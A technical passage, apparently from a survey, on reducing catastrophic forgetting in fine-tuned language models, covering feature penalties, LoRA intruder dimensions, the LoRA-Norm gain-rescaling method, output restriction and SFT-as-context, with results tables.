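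The version without stored data is more selective, but its results are weaker. On Llama, it reduced forgetting only from 5.1 to 4.5 points. On TRACE with Gemma, its lead over EWC in final score was within the variation between runs. O-LoRA had the best final score there without restricting features, so a feature penalty is not the only way to retain earlier tasks.

Ning and colleagues added a second term that requires the features a new task uses to change by at least a minimum amount. In single runs on Gemma, the protective term alone raised the final score from 35.1 to 48.0, and adding the second term raised it to 53.8. The share of each earlier score that the model retained also rose, from 84.5% to 90.8%. This suggests that not every change in features causes forgetting, because forcing some features to change should otherwise have made retention worse.

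They argue that EWC is too blunt because each weight serves many concepts. In their calculations, protecting the neurons important to one task constrained another task's features at 91% to 96% of the rate for the first task's own features. Protecting features instead of neurons reduced this to 43% to 61%. This supports their explanation, but they chose the important neurons by their effect on the loss and the important features by their activity, so the two groups differ in more than one way.

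All of these language-model tests measure how much a model forgets tasks it learned earlier in the same sequence. They don't show whether a feature penalty would have preserved an ability the model had before fine-tuning, like Qwen2.5-7B's common-sense reasoning.

### LoRA and intruder dimensions

LoRA restricts the weights, because it trains only a small addition to each frozen matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + c\,BA$$

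The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $c$ is a fixed scale. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The addition then depends on at most 16 independent input directions, but the formula doesn't limit how large its output can be.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA usually learned less of the new material but kept more of their old abilities. Part of LoRA's protection may therefore come from learning less.

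*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) identifies a possible source of forgetting in LoRA, which it calls intruder dimensions. These are singular vectors that are among the strongest in the combined matrix $W$ but resemble none of those in the pretrained matrix $W_0$.

A small example shows how one can arise. Suppose $W_0$ has singular values of 2 and 1 and ignores a third direction. If LoRA adds a response of strength 3 along that direction, the matrix gains a singular value of 3, which is now its largest. At 30% of that strength, the new singular value would be 0.9, the smallest of the three.

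More recent results confirm that LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Ning and colleagues, the unprotected models that lost 18.5 points on TRACE were all trained with LoRA.

### LoRA-Norm

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, found that a few directions dominate a typical LoRA update. Their method, LoRA-Norm, edits the update after training and needs no further data. For each matrix it works as follows:

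1. Write the update as $BA = U\,\text{diag}(\sigma)\,V^\top$. Its singular vectors are the directions, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ are their gains.
2. Divide all the gains by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that each lies between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each gain $x$ with $x(3.4445 - 4.7750x^2 + 2.0315x^4)$, four times in a row. This raises small gains quickly.
4. Apply $x(2 - 1.5x^2 + 0.5x^4)$ once, which brings the gains closer to 1.
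5. Set any negative gain to zero, then rescale the gains so that their sum is the same as before.
6. Rebuild $B$ and $A$ from the old directions and the new gains.

For example, gains of 9, 1, 1 and 1 all become about 3. Their sum is still 12, but the sum of their squares falls from 84 to 36. LoRA-Norm therefore makes the update weaker overall as well as more even.

Tian and colleagues tested it on 18 LoRA updates. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on programming, mathematics and following instructions, with three runs for each model and task. They measured forgetting on the two tasks not used in training and on a group of common-sense tests, as the average drop from the original model's scores, with gains counted as zero.

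They also shrank each original update without evening out its gains, so that its average squared contribution to each layer's output matched that of the LoRA-Norm version.

| Model | New task | Other abilities | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.47 | 69.99 | 0 |
| LoRA | 68.00 | 69.55 | 2.71 |
| LoRA-Norm | 72.08 | 72.79 | 0.34 |
| LoRA, shrunk to match | 72.70 | 72.47 | 0.52 |

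Simply shrinking the updates reproduced nearly all of LoRA-Norm's benefit. LoRA-Norm had slightly less forgetting, but the differences in the other two scores were too small to distinguish from zero. The main problem with these updates seems to have been their size. On average, LoRA-Norm cut the squared amount they added to layer outputs to about a tenth.

Shrinking an update keeps its directions in the same proportions, so this result supports a causal link between the size of an update and forgetting. But shrinking also reduces the update's effects on activations, features and output probabilities together, so the experiment can't show which of these matters for forgetting. Tian and colleagues measured how strongly each LoRA direction responded to text, but not how sparse features changed.

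The new task also improved, so the original updates were too strong even for learning that task. A well-tuned LoRA run may have less to gain. The benefit varied widely, with programming scores rising by 10.4 points on Qwen and 0.2 on Llama. After instruction training on Qwen, LoRA-Norm lowered the average for other abilities from 85.6 to 84.9. The forgetting score did not reflect this drop because both models still scored above the original in every category.

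### Restricting outputs or keeping the old model

Fine-tuning can also limit changes to the model's outputs while letting its features change. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data and penalises that change during fine-tuning. Replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting in base and instruction-tuned models. However, some forgetting is unavoidable when a model has too little capacity, and even a model with enough capacity can forget if the optimisation goes badly. Training on the model's own answers also tends to keep outputs close to the base model's, without an explicit penalty.

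*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* addresses forgetting by keeping both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The base model then receives the question, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. The method itself changes no weights and places no restrictions on either model.

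The researchers tested 19 pairs of models. The table gives average scores for eight pairs fine-tuned on mathematics (the first two rows) and eight fine-tuned on programming (the last two).

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
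| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |

The combination keeps most of the new skill and most of the old ones. This result is little evidence about whether changed features cause forgetting, because the model that generates the reply was never fine-tuned.

A second attempt alone does not explain the gains from SFT-as-context. On a nutrition task, the base model's average error was 35.3 without an earlier answer to read, 36.6 when it read its own first answer, and 18.4 when it read the fine-tuned model's answer. On questions in other languages, the fine-tuned model replied in the right language only 1.3% of the time when given its own answer, compared with 73.7% for SFT-as-context.

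The researchers also measured attention, which shows how much each part of the prompt contributes as the model writes. The base model gave 37% of its attention to the fine-tuned model's answer on nutrition questions and 15% on unrelated ones, where the fine-tuned model often made up its answer. The researchers did not compare the two models' features. The method requires running both models for every question.
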